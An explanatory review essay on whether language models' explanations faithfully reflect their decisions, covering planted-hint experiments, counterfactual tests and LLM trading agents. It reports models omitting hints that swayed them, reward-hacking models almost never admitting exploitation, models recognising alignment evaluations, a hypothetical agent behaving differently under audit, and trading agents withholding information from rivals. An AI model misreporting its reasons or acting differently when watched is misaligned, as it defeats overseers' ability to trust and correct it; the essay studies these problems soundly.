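In 2025 a team at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in prompts for two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Because the team had planted the hints, it knew what a faithful explanation should mention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

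*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes these results and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share they acknowledged in the chain of thought ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share varied little with model size but greatly with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

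Another of Young's results matters more to someone who sees only the published text. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. However, the prompt told them to select one answer and apparently did not ask them to justify it, so many of the answers may have been too short to mention anything.

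### What a missing hint proves

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were blunter, and the model may have changed between the tests, but the scoring method also affects the rate. Young (2026, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

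Two methods of scoring explanations gave 97.3% and 53.9% for hints from an expert. The first mostly looked for a mention of the hint, while the second asked an LLM whether the answer depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B will pass the first test and probably fail the second. The choice of method also changes how models rank, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

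An omission may also prove less than it seems to. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so a missing hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They ran small models 128 times on each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention the hint:

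$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those in which it mentioned the hint. For one of Google's Gemma 3 models given hints from a professor, the chance was close to 90% with 16 explanations.

This does little to help someone who reads only one explanation. If each explanation has a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it, but a single published rationale will still omit it seven times in eight. Extra attempts hardly helped when the researchers put the hint in metadata or marked the answer with black squares.

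Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning could affect the answer without mentioning the hint. They took chains of thought that left it out and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one.

### Training a model to admit hints

A model can learn to pass this kind of test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model a question with a hint, then had a second model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning and predict how it would answer without the hint. If the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence correctly, and Hase and Potts trained the model on the rewritten reasoning.

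In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion, called the offence minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. The training changed the explanation but not the behaviour, as Hase and Potts intended.

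On one set of questions, the training raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The paper's headline improvement is 35 points on a score that combines catches and false alarms. When Hase and Potts ran the same training on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets, that gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than better reasoning.

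The difference in scale can't explain the gap between the 35 and the 2. If a hint changes a third of the answers, raising the catch rate from 12% to 87% adds about 25 points of accuracy.

Hase and Potts found no transfer between hints and ordinary variations. Models that learned to acknowledge hints for an answer improved little at acknowledging hints against one, such as a note that marks an option as incorrect. A high score on planted hints may therefore show only that a model has learned to mention them. Mayne and colleagues point out that the test is also becoming less useful, because stronger models follow the hints less often and leave researchers with fewer cases to measure.

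### Ordinary cases

Mayne and colleagues used no hints. They took both the original and the altered case in each pair from existing data, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

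Every model's explanations helped, raising the accuracy of the five predictors by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. That is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

| Model that explains itself | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (smallest tested) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
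| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models wrote the least useful explanations, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, did slightly better than GPT-5.2. More reasoning before the answer helped little or not at all. The Qwen models' explanations for users were more helpful than their chains of thought, perhaps because they were much shorter (an average of 135 words, compared with 722). A fuller record may be better for detecting a planted hint but worse for showing a reader how the model usually decides.

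The models were often bad at the tasks themselves. Explanations helped most on the diabetes questions, with a normalised gain of 42.8%, but no model answered more than about 67% of those questions correctly. Readers would have learned more about how a model judges patients than about who has diabetes. The models also rated their own confidence. Explanations given with high confidence raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for those given with low confidence, even though the high-confidence answers were right less often.

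Randomness in the models' answers accounts for part of what the explanations missed. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B repeatedly and found that its answers varied enough to limit even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question to a gain of 77.8%. The explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the explanations, the predictors or both.

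### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation could help a predictor without containing anything that only the model could know. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with an outsider's rationale, written by a model from a different family. (Google's Gemma and Gemini count as separate families.)

In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but their explanations differed. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined the company recently, while Claude stressed that her salary was low and her post junior, given her age and degree. In the altered case, she had worked there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read each model's own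 explanation, but got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

On average the difference was much smaller. A model's own explanations gave a normalised gain of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family of models, and outsiders' gave 28.0% to 33.2%, or roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an observer lacks. The advantage was consistent across all five families and helps readers whatever its cause, but the cause could be more ordinary. A model that tends to give weight to how long people have been in a job will probably both base decisions on it and mention it in its explanations, without inspecting its own workings.

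Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access in a different way and found none. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. When the change removed a planted opinion, the untrained Qwen3-8B always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, whether or not the opinion had affected the model's behaviour.

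Both improved substantially after training on the results of tens of thousands of such experiments. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other as to itself. Anyone who studied the models' behaviour carefully could apparently have learned the same things.

The two results don't quite contradict each other, since one concerns explanations from untrained models and the other concerns yes-or-no predictions after training. The earlier studies that Karvonen and colleagues cite also conflict with one another. One of them, which used planted hints, did find privileged access in the same pair of models. If the advantage exists, it is small and easily lost.

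### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and roughly 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. The label is a little harsh, because in some of these cases the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

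The clearest example is a dilemma about a self-driving car that can't brake. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which a reader couldn't have predicted from the explanation.

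Each model answered each version only once, so this pair of answers could be a fluke. But Claude Opus 4.5 made the same reversal on the same question, also after citing a principle against taking action to harm people, which makes a fluke less likely.

The normalised gain was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0% overall. It was negative for some models, including Gemma 3 12B, whose moral choices were easier to predict without its explanations. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the gains were 2.9% and 9.4% for two models whose gains on the main datasets were about 35%.

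One case fits the suspicion that models hide their prejudices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, giving her executive job as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a Black divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the case can't show which of them mattered.

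In the income dataset, however, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.83 times as common when the patient's radiotherapy changed. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use complicated medical and economic facts, which may be true on average but not for every applicant.

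### Odd behaviour in open-ended conversations

Most requests to a language model don't come as a list of patient features. Karvonen and colleagues started from a large collection of real conversations with a chatbot, with a small share of tasks for AI agents added, and looked for behaviour that was hard to explain. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts.
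2. Have another LLM read the responses and flag anything unexpected.
3. Have an LLM agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate LLM judge whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

The mistake about the "max" and "min" labels came from this procedure. In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its chain of thought it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigators moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. This is a real instance of the earlier example in which the pump maker came first in the agent's list of companies.

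Karvonen and colleagues asked the model why it had behaved as it did. Five simulators, ranging from the fairly weak Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, with and without the explanation. The untrained model's explanations did not improve any simulator's predictions.

Training the model to explain itself produced explanations that helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones. The training examples were reports that named the causes of a behaviour and listed the experiments that supported them, often with measured percentages. The model learned to write in this style without running the experiments. It made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of them were wrong. Strong simulators did worse because they abandoned good guesses of their own in favour of these claims, while weak ones had few good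 guesses to lose.

The researchers also gave Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and a third breaks them down into labelled features. In judging edits for Gemma 3 27B, Opus scored an AUC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools.

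These tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers had trained an odd behaviour into a model and its traces stood out. In ordinary conversations, the cause and the behaviour are usually both visible in the text already, but the predictor lacks the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and the descriptions in ordinary language stated the link for only three.

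### When people read the explanations

All the predictors so far were LLMs, but Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may have come from practice. A rationale that makes readers much more confident but barely more accurate could do harm, because they may stop checking.

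The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped them predict the model's answer to a follow-up question when it stated a rule that also applied to that question. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred how it would answer a question about police officers. Explanations seemed to make predictions worse when they contained a vivid but irrelevant detail.

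LLMs seem to be a poor substitute for human readers in these experiments. The LLM judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, and LLM judges gained far more from explanations than people did. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, so newer explanations may help people more. But the gains that Mayne and colleagues report are for LLMs, which read every word, rather than for people.

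### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.2% to 80.3%, but Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift from the same model's explanations. The choice of model therefore doesn't explain the conflict between the two studies. Karvonen and colleagues turned off the model's chain of thought, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because extra reasoning made so little difference to the models for which Mayne and colleagues varied it.

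The task is a more likely cause, and the one Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient record in the first study has about ten features, and the altered record differs in at most two of them, so an explanation that lists the most important features will cover many of the possible changes. An open-ended prompt can be changed in far more ways, and an explanation may correctly identify one cause but not cover the edit that the simulator has to judge.

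The studies also differ in their baseline, which is what the predictor sees without the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' study, it sees only the question and a bare answer such as "yes". In Karvonen and colleagues' study, it sees the whole conversation, including a response that may run to several paragraphs and already give reasons, so an explanation has less to add. Similarly, a long report adds less for an investor who already has the analyst's forecasts.

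The studies also chose their cases differently. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary records, where a sensible account of how anyone would judge a patient is often right. That would also explain why outsiders' explanations did so well. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour that another LLM judged surprising, and tested edits that an investigator had thought might matter. This search removed most of the cases in which a sensible account would have been right, so such an account will often be wrong on the rest. For their ordinary variations, Hase and Potts similarly kept only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, and they found a gain of about 2 points.

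In Hong and Roth's study, the effect of the same explanations varied with the follow-up questions. People's accuracy rose by 6 points on questions that added background facts but fell by 2 points on those that GPT-3.5 had written. The effect also depends on the predictors' habits. Hong and Roth's LLM judges tended to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, whereas Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected answers to change too often. Explanations usually reduced both errors, so their measured benefit depends on how often the test allows each error.

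If this account is right, a model's explanation is most useful for routine decisions and least useful for surprising ones, but people tend to ask for reasons when a decision surprises them. To confirm this account, researchers would need to test routine and surprising cases from the same task, with the same predictors and baseline.

### From tests to deployment

A model may behave differently when a task looks like a test than when it is handling a real loan application. In 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified when it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

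Mayne and colleagues found few signs of this in their own data. They had three LLMs rate more than 145,000 explanations for awareness that the scenario was artificial, and only six explanations were rated as strong evidence by any of the three. In four of these, Gemini 3 Pro had recognised the diabetes dataset. In the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 objected that a moral dilemma was contrived. But this count includes only suspicions that a model stated in its explanation, and the hint experiments show that models often leave out things that influenced them.

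Counterfactual tests are badly suited to detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They reveal what drives a decision by changing it, but this suspicion stays the same in the original and altered cases. For example, a loan agent might decide by income whenever an application looks like part of an audit, and by postcode otherwise, but always cite income. Its explanations would predict its decisions perfectly during an audit but would be false the rest of the time. Karvonen and colleagues mention unspoken awareness of a test as a case with no clean counterfactual, and they regard the tools' failure on easier questions as a bad sign for detecting it.

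An operator can reduce the problem by taking real applications from the agent's records, changing one fact in each, and running them with the same instructions and format as live ones. It should also rerun some applications unchanged. If the agent approves 60% of these unchanged applications in the test but approved 40% of them live, something about the test has affected its behaviour, and its explanations in the test are a poor guide to its live decisions. Matching rates would be reassuring, but they wouldn't prove that the reasons were the same.

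Incentives may differ too. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study had nothing obvious to gain by misreporting how they judged a patient, and the study leaves open whether its result holds for models that do. Anthropic's experiment is discouraging on this point, since models rewarded in training for exploiting hints almost never mentioned doing so. A company that trains its agent by rewarding profit or approved loans, and never checks the agent's reasons, creates conditions closer to Anthropic's experiment than to Mayne and colleagues' study.

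## AI trading agents: do their words match their trades?

Rewarding a trading agent for profit does little to encourage good explanations, but the agent is easy to check. Researchers can store every note it writes, match each note with the orders that followed, and see later whether those orders made money. In the experiments so far, agents usually buy when their notes favor buying, but it is much harder to tell from the notes why they bought.

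### Plans that predict orders

In Ouyang and Sui's simulated market, agents trade shares of a single stock. Each round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last round, the market buys back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 in every round, and the agents' instructions include this value. Prices still rose above 14 on average in the early rounds, then fell back.

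Ouyang and Sui scored each agent's private files, one of plans and one of lessons. A file got 1 if it had more buying words than selling words, −1 if it had more selling words, and 0 otherwise. They then used the score to predict whether the agent would be a net buyer in the next round:

$$\text{Buy}_{i,t+1} = \beta\,S_{i,t} + a_i + b_t + c_m + e$$

$S_{i,t}$ is the score of agent $i$'s file in round $t$. The terms $a_i$, $b_t$ and $c_m$ account for average differences between agents, round numbers and market runs, and $e$ is the residual.

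In 68,739 observations, $\beta$ was 0.20 for plans (t-statistic 74) and 0.17 for lessons (t-statistic 39). So an agent whose plan leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to buy than one with a balanced plan, and about 40 points more likely than one whose plan leaned towards selling. Plans and trades may match more closely than this, because a word count treats "do not buy above 14" as a sign of buying.

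These results don't show how much information the text adds, because the published table doesn't give the R² of the same regression without the text. A rough comparison is possible with a separate regression that used the agent's price forecast instead of the plan. It explained about 52% of the variation in buying, compared with 55% for the regression with the plan, though the samples differed slightly. The plan therefore seems to be at least as good a guide to the next order as the forecast.

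The link between text and forecasts is weaker. The plan's score predicted the return that the agent expected over the next round with a coefficient of 0.404, but this fell to 0.103 and was no longer significant once Ouyang and Sui controlled for the round and market movements. We would expect this if market conditions shaped both the plan and the forecast. The lessons file's coefficient fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.855 to 0.449, and both files still predicted forecasts for ten rounds ahead.

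### Did the plan cause the trade?

Ouyang and Sui call the text "a primary, causal driver" of trading. For that to be true, the text must come before the decision, but the order is unclear. According to the body of the paper, agents update their files before they forecast and trade. But in the answer format in the appendix, the agent writes a short analysis, then its forecasts, then its orders, and then the two files.

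A plan can't influence an order written before it in the same answer, but it can still influence the next round's order, because the agent receives its files again at the start of that round. The forecast regressions date both the text and the forecast to the end of the same round, so the agent may sometimes have made the forecast first and written a plan to suit it.

The regression also controls only partly for rising prices, which could produce both the plan and the order. It accounts for average differences between runs and between round numbers, but not for what happened in a particular round of a particular run. Comparing agents within the same run and round would solve this problem, but the agents would still differ in how much cash they held. The rules forbid borrowing, so an agent that has spent its cash can't buy and presumably won't plan to.

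Some evidence suggests that the agents' written text affects their trades. The agents traded on their forecasts more consistently than earlier research had found for human investors. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because a language model writes its order as a continuation of the text before it, which includes the forecast. Niu and colleagues' trader provides further evidence, since it repeated its decisions more often when it kept its written analysis.

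But a plan can cause an order without revealing the reason for it. An agent that writes "buy two shares next round if the price is below 15" may just follow that instruction when it reads the file. A reader still doesn't know whether the plan was based on the shares' dividends or on their rising price.

Ouyang and Sui had another LLM, DeepSeek, score the files from 0 to 1 for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the lessons files' scores were 0.21 higher for the hope of reselling at a higher price and 0.18 higher for following price trends. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents often knew the share was overpriced and bought it anyway.

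However, the prompt for DeepSeek included the current price, the share's true value and recent returns, which showed whether there was a bubble. This may have led DeepSeek to classify an ambiguous remark about selling later as speculation. An easy check would be to have DeepSeek judge the text again without seeing the prices.

The prompt experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. For each kind of reasoning, Ouyang and Sui wrote one instruction that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave the instruction to every agent in the market. The benchmark result was 16.96. Encouraging agents to follow trends raised it to 22.28, and discouraging them lowered it to 15.44. (The benchmark is the same for all twenty kinds of reasoning, so these figures appear to be average prices, although the paper describes them as changes in the reasoning itself.)

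So instructions can move prices. That doesn't show that the agents' notes do, because an instruction might change the notes and the orders separately.

The agents' notes may not show everything that drove their trades. An instruction against "new era thinking", the belief that this time is different, lowered the price by about 2. Yet the agents' scores for that kind of reasoning were the same to three decimal places whether or not there was a bubble. The instruction may have worked by reminding agents of the share's true value, as the one against following trends did. Or the belief may have affected their trades without appearing in their notes.

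Researchers could test this directly by editing the agent's notes. They could replace a plan to buy with a plan to sell, keep the prices and the agent's holdings the same, and rerun the next round. If the order changed, the plan influenced it. They could then keep the plan but change the reason given for it, which would show whether the reason mattered too.

Developers can also build a system whose words and actions always match. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), agents decide whether to escalate security alerts, and the software discards any rationale that contradicts the chosen action. If other agents will see the rationale, the model writes a new one that fits the action.

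### What agents tell their rivals

Ouyang and Sui's agents wrote only for themselves. Galanis's agents could also post comments for the agents they traded against, which gave them a motive to withhold information.

The contract in these markets pays 1 if a company's profits pass a target. That depends on the answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in one country exceeded 1 million. In the easiest version, each of the three agents knows one answer, and the contract pays if at least two answers are yes. In the hardest version, each agent knows two answers, and the contract pays only if *exactly* two are yes. All three are yes, so each agent sees two yeses and can't tell whether the third answer is also yes.

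The agents take turns for three, six or nine rounds. At each turn the prompt asks for a trade, a private justification and, in half of the markets, a public comment. Galanis compared the private and public texts in three ways:

- **Similarity.** This is the cosine similarity of the two texts' wording.
- **Word gap.** This is the number of words in the private text minus the number in the public one. Galanis calls it information hoarding.
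- **Honesty.** Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged whether the public comment revealed the agent's private information, kept it back or stated the opposite.

The agents' private texts averaged 83.5 words and their public ones 40. The private texts were longer on average in 99% of markets. Galanis interprets this difference as agents withholding information.

But the 99% figure comes from counting words, and length is a poor measure of how much a text reveals. In the easiest version, the eight words "Sales in country A did exceed 1 million" reveal everything the agent knows. The prompt also asked for a justification in private and only a comment in public, which would make the private text longer even if the agent had nothing to hide. Similarity has much the same weakness, because a private note full of price calculations will share few words with an honest summary. A private note can also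 be longer than the public comment without contradicting it, whereas the Merrill Lynch e-mails did contradict published ratings.

The honesty judgments are more useful. Agents revealed less in the harder markets. Telling them to maximise their profits over all rounds instead of just the current one made no clear difference. Agents that received a summary of results from earlier markets had about 2.4 times the odds of making a less honest comment ($e^{0.861}$). The summary included the finding that public comments had not affected accuracy, but it also included much else, such as how capable each rival was, so we can't tell which part mattered. Galanis also ran these markets after the others instead of assigning the summary at random.

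Agents were most guarded in round 1 and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Good planning doesn't seem to fully explain this pattern. An agent with no trades left has no reason to keep a secret, but in nine-round markets the agent trading in round 6 was also more open, even though it still had a trade to make in round 9. The agents that traded first and second in those markets did not become noticeably more open at their own last turns.

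Galanis thinks the agents were reacting to the numbers 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market. Those rounds were always the third agent's turn, so its place in the order might also explain the pattern. In either case, how candid a comment was depended partly on something unrelated to the company.

Galanis compared markets with and without comments. Because every agent could already see the others' trades, the comparison comes close to testing whether comments add information beyond the trades. Comments made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final price. The test was reasonably sensitive, with a four-in-five chance of detecting a change in the average error of about 7% of a standard deviation.

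In the easier markets, comments could add little information because the trades usually revealed the answer. In the hardest markets, the first agent could have given the others what they needed to solve the puzzle by honestly disclosing both of its facts in a single comment, because each of them was missing one of the two.

In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. These three models did better in the easier markets than the models tested in January. In one of the four versions, they reached the right price in all 144 markets, compared with 69.3% for the January models. The table shows how the hardest markets ended.

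| Final price | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Confidently wrong | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Close to 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |

The more capable models were less often confidently wrong but no more often right. These figures describe prices, so they don't show whether newer models write more honest comments, but they do limit how much the comments can have helped. Only 24 of the 144 hardest April markets ended close to the truth. If half of the 144 allowed comments, as in January, then at least two-thirds of those 72 markets failed, since no more than 24 can have succeeded. The agents may not have disclosed their facts, or their rivals may not have believed the information or known how to use it.

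### Better arguments, similar returns

A reader who can't rerun an agent might judge its rationale as a teacher judges an essay, by looking for clear logic and good evidence. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, tested whether rationales that score well on such criteria come with better investments. Their procedure was:

1. Give several agents a memo of financial data from the previous quarter. Each agent has a role, such as valuing companies or assessing risk, and proposes a portfolio.
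2. Have the agents criticise one another's proposals and revise their own.
3. Have GPT-5 score the reasoning from 0 to 1 for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and the soundness of its causal claims, and average the four.
4. Combine the revised proposals into one portfolio and calculate how it would have performed over the next quarter.

In 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.03 with the portfolio's return and 0.07 with its risk-adjusted Sharpe ratio. Neither correlation was significant. Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same quarter and the same shares, and the run with better reasoning did not tend to perform better.

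This evidence is weaker than you might expect from 210 runs. The scores barely varied, with an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so they were unlikely to predict anything. The runs also covered only 35 combinations of quarter and shares, each used six times.

Changing the prompts made a bigger difference to the scores. More detailed instructions raised the average from 0.72 to 0.84. Across the 35 scenarios, portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 0.65% a quarter with the basic prompt, 1.12% with an intermediate prompt and 0.57% with the most detailed one. With so few scenarios, the differences between prompts could easily be due to chance.

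The detailed prompts asked for much of what the scoring system rewarded: causes, evidence, and facts that would change the agent's decision. A higher score therefore partly shows that the agent followed instructions. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents learned to write better arguments without necessarily making better predictions. The agents with the most detailed prompt also kept 17% of their money in cash, compared with 8% under the basic prompt. A sound argument for caution is easier to write than one for a bold investment, whichever turns out to be more profitable.

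So a well-argued rationale isn't a reason to expect a better trade, but it could still contain useful information. A single quality score discards most of what a text contains, as a single tone score does with an analyst's report. Researchers would have to analyze the content of the rationales, such as which risks the agent mentions, to learn whether they add information beyond what the portfolio shows. They may not find much, because these agents had only public information.

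Huang and colleagues also report 17 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed the economy while GPT-5-mini assessed risk and made the final choice. The most common problem, in 10 of the 17, was coherent reasoning followed by a portfolio that didn't fit it.

The tasks are very different, which may explain why words and trades seem to match more closely in Ouyang and Sui's market. An agent that plans to buy the only share on offer can hardly misunderstand its own plan. Turning an argument about inflation into portfolio percentages for perhaps a dozen companies can go wrong in many ways. When several agents contribute, one may write the argument and another choose the portfolio.

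### What live agents cite

Models tested on past quarters may also remember from their training data which shares did well, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) avoided this problem by testing 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model used simulated money to manage one portfolio of 15 large American shares and cash, and another of bets on Polymarket, a prediction market.

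Another LLM checked whether each day's reasoning mentioned the news, past prices or the agent's current holdings. News came up most often, followed by past prices and then holdings. Agents mentioned news more often on Polymarket and price trends more often in the stock market.

Yu and colleagues treat these counts as evidence of how agents decide. But the prompt contained all three kinds of information, and an agent can mention a headline that didn't affect its decision. Testing whether the headline affected the decision would require removing it and running the agent again.

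Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents benefited from recent information by recalculating the returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from several days earlier. On Polymarket, the delay cost the agents about 2%. In the share market, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%. The agents therefore gained almost nothing from keeping up to date when trading shares, although their explanations often cited the latest news and prices.

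Some explanations were more specific than others. GPT-4.1, which earned the most in the share market, bought more technology shares on 28 August and cited "strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment", a reason that would fit almost any rally. Grok-3 put the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 at 0.15 on 13 October and 0.22 on 17 October. Readers couldn't have worked out those estimates from the size of Grok-3's bet alone, and they could later compare them with what happened.

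Records like these would make it possible to test whether explanations add information, which counting the sources that agents cite doesn't measure. A baseline model would use an agent's portfolio today, recent prices and the headlines it received to predict how it changes its portfolio tomorrow. Adding today's explanation to the model would show whether the text improves the prediction. With 21 agents and 50 days, there would be about 1,050 explanations for each market. Predicting returns would be harder, because all 21 agents traded on the same 50 days and a few unusual days could decide the result.

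### Agents that follow an analyst's rating

When share prices fell sharply on 10 October, several of Yu and colleagues' agents gave similar reasons for holding more cash. They had all seen the same fall, so the similarity isn't evidence of herding. To detect herding, an experimenter has to control what each agent knows about other people's opinions.

Hansen and Lee gave each agent a private signal and showed it earlier trades. Agents that read analysts' reports face a different kind of influence, because the opinion and the evidence come in the same document.

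Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave language models 8,868 analysts' reports and asked them to give each company their own rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The first sentence of each report contained the analyst's rating. Hu and Zhao kept that sentence in one version of the report, removed it in another, and replaced the rating with a false one in a third. They counted how often the model's rating matched the one in the report or, where they had removed it, the analyst's original rating.

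GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when the report included the rating and 87.4% when the rating was removed. For Claude 4 Sonnet, agreement fell from 90.6% to 79.5%. It isn't surprising that most of the agreement remained, because the rest of the report, about 4,000 tokens on average, still contained the analyst's case. Analysts were also bullish in 72% of the reports, so a model that always answered "bullish" would have matched them that often.

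Hu and Zhao call the increase herding, but it may not be herding in the stricter sense used for cascades, because the models had no private information to ignore. A model could reasonably treat an expert's rating as evidence. The false ratings are a better test because they contradicted the rest of the report. According to Hu and Zhao, even GPT-5 and GPT-4 sometimes followed them.

Agreeing with the analysts didn't make the models accurate. Hu and Zhao used later share returns to class 30% of the cases as bullish, 30% as bearish and 40% as neutral. Models that saw the analyst's rating were right about 33% of the time, much like the analysts themselves. We can compare this with what would happen if someone shuffled the analysts' ratings among the companies. Analysts were bullish in about 72% of cases, neutral in 27% and almost never bearish, so the shuffled ratings would be right in about

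$$0.72 \times 0.30 + 0.27 \times 0.40 \approx 0.32$$

of cases. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. This is a harsh standard, because analysts don't write their ratings to predict these particular categories, but it gives a model little reason to copy them.

Removing sentences with strongly opinionated wording improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, especially for small models such as Qwen3-8B. Persuasive language in an analyst's report may therefore mislead a model, much as it might a person.

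If a rating sways a model, a faithful rationale should mention it. Hu and Zhao's herding score counts only the ratings, so it can't show whether the models' explanations did so. The prompt also required the answer before the reason, so a model had already chosen its rating when it began to explain it, unless it had reasoned privately first.

The false ratings would make a good test of faithfulness. Researchers could take the cases where a false rating changed the model's answer and count how many explanations mention the rating. This would be a planted-hint experiment using the kind of hint that financial agents encounter in ordinary work. The earlier experiments suggest that many explanations would omit the rating.

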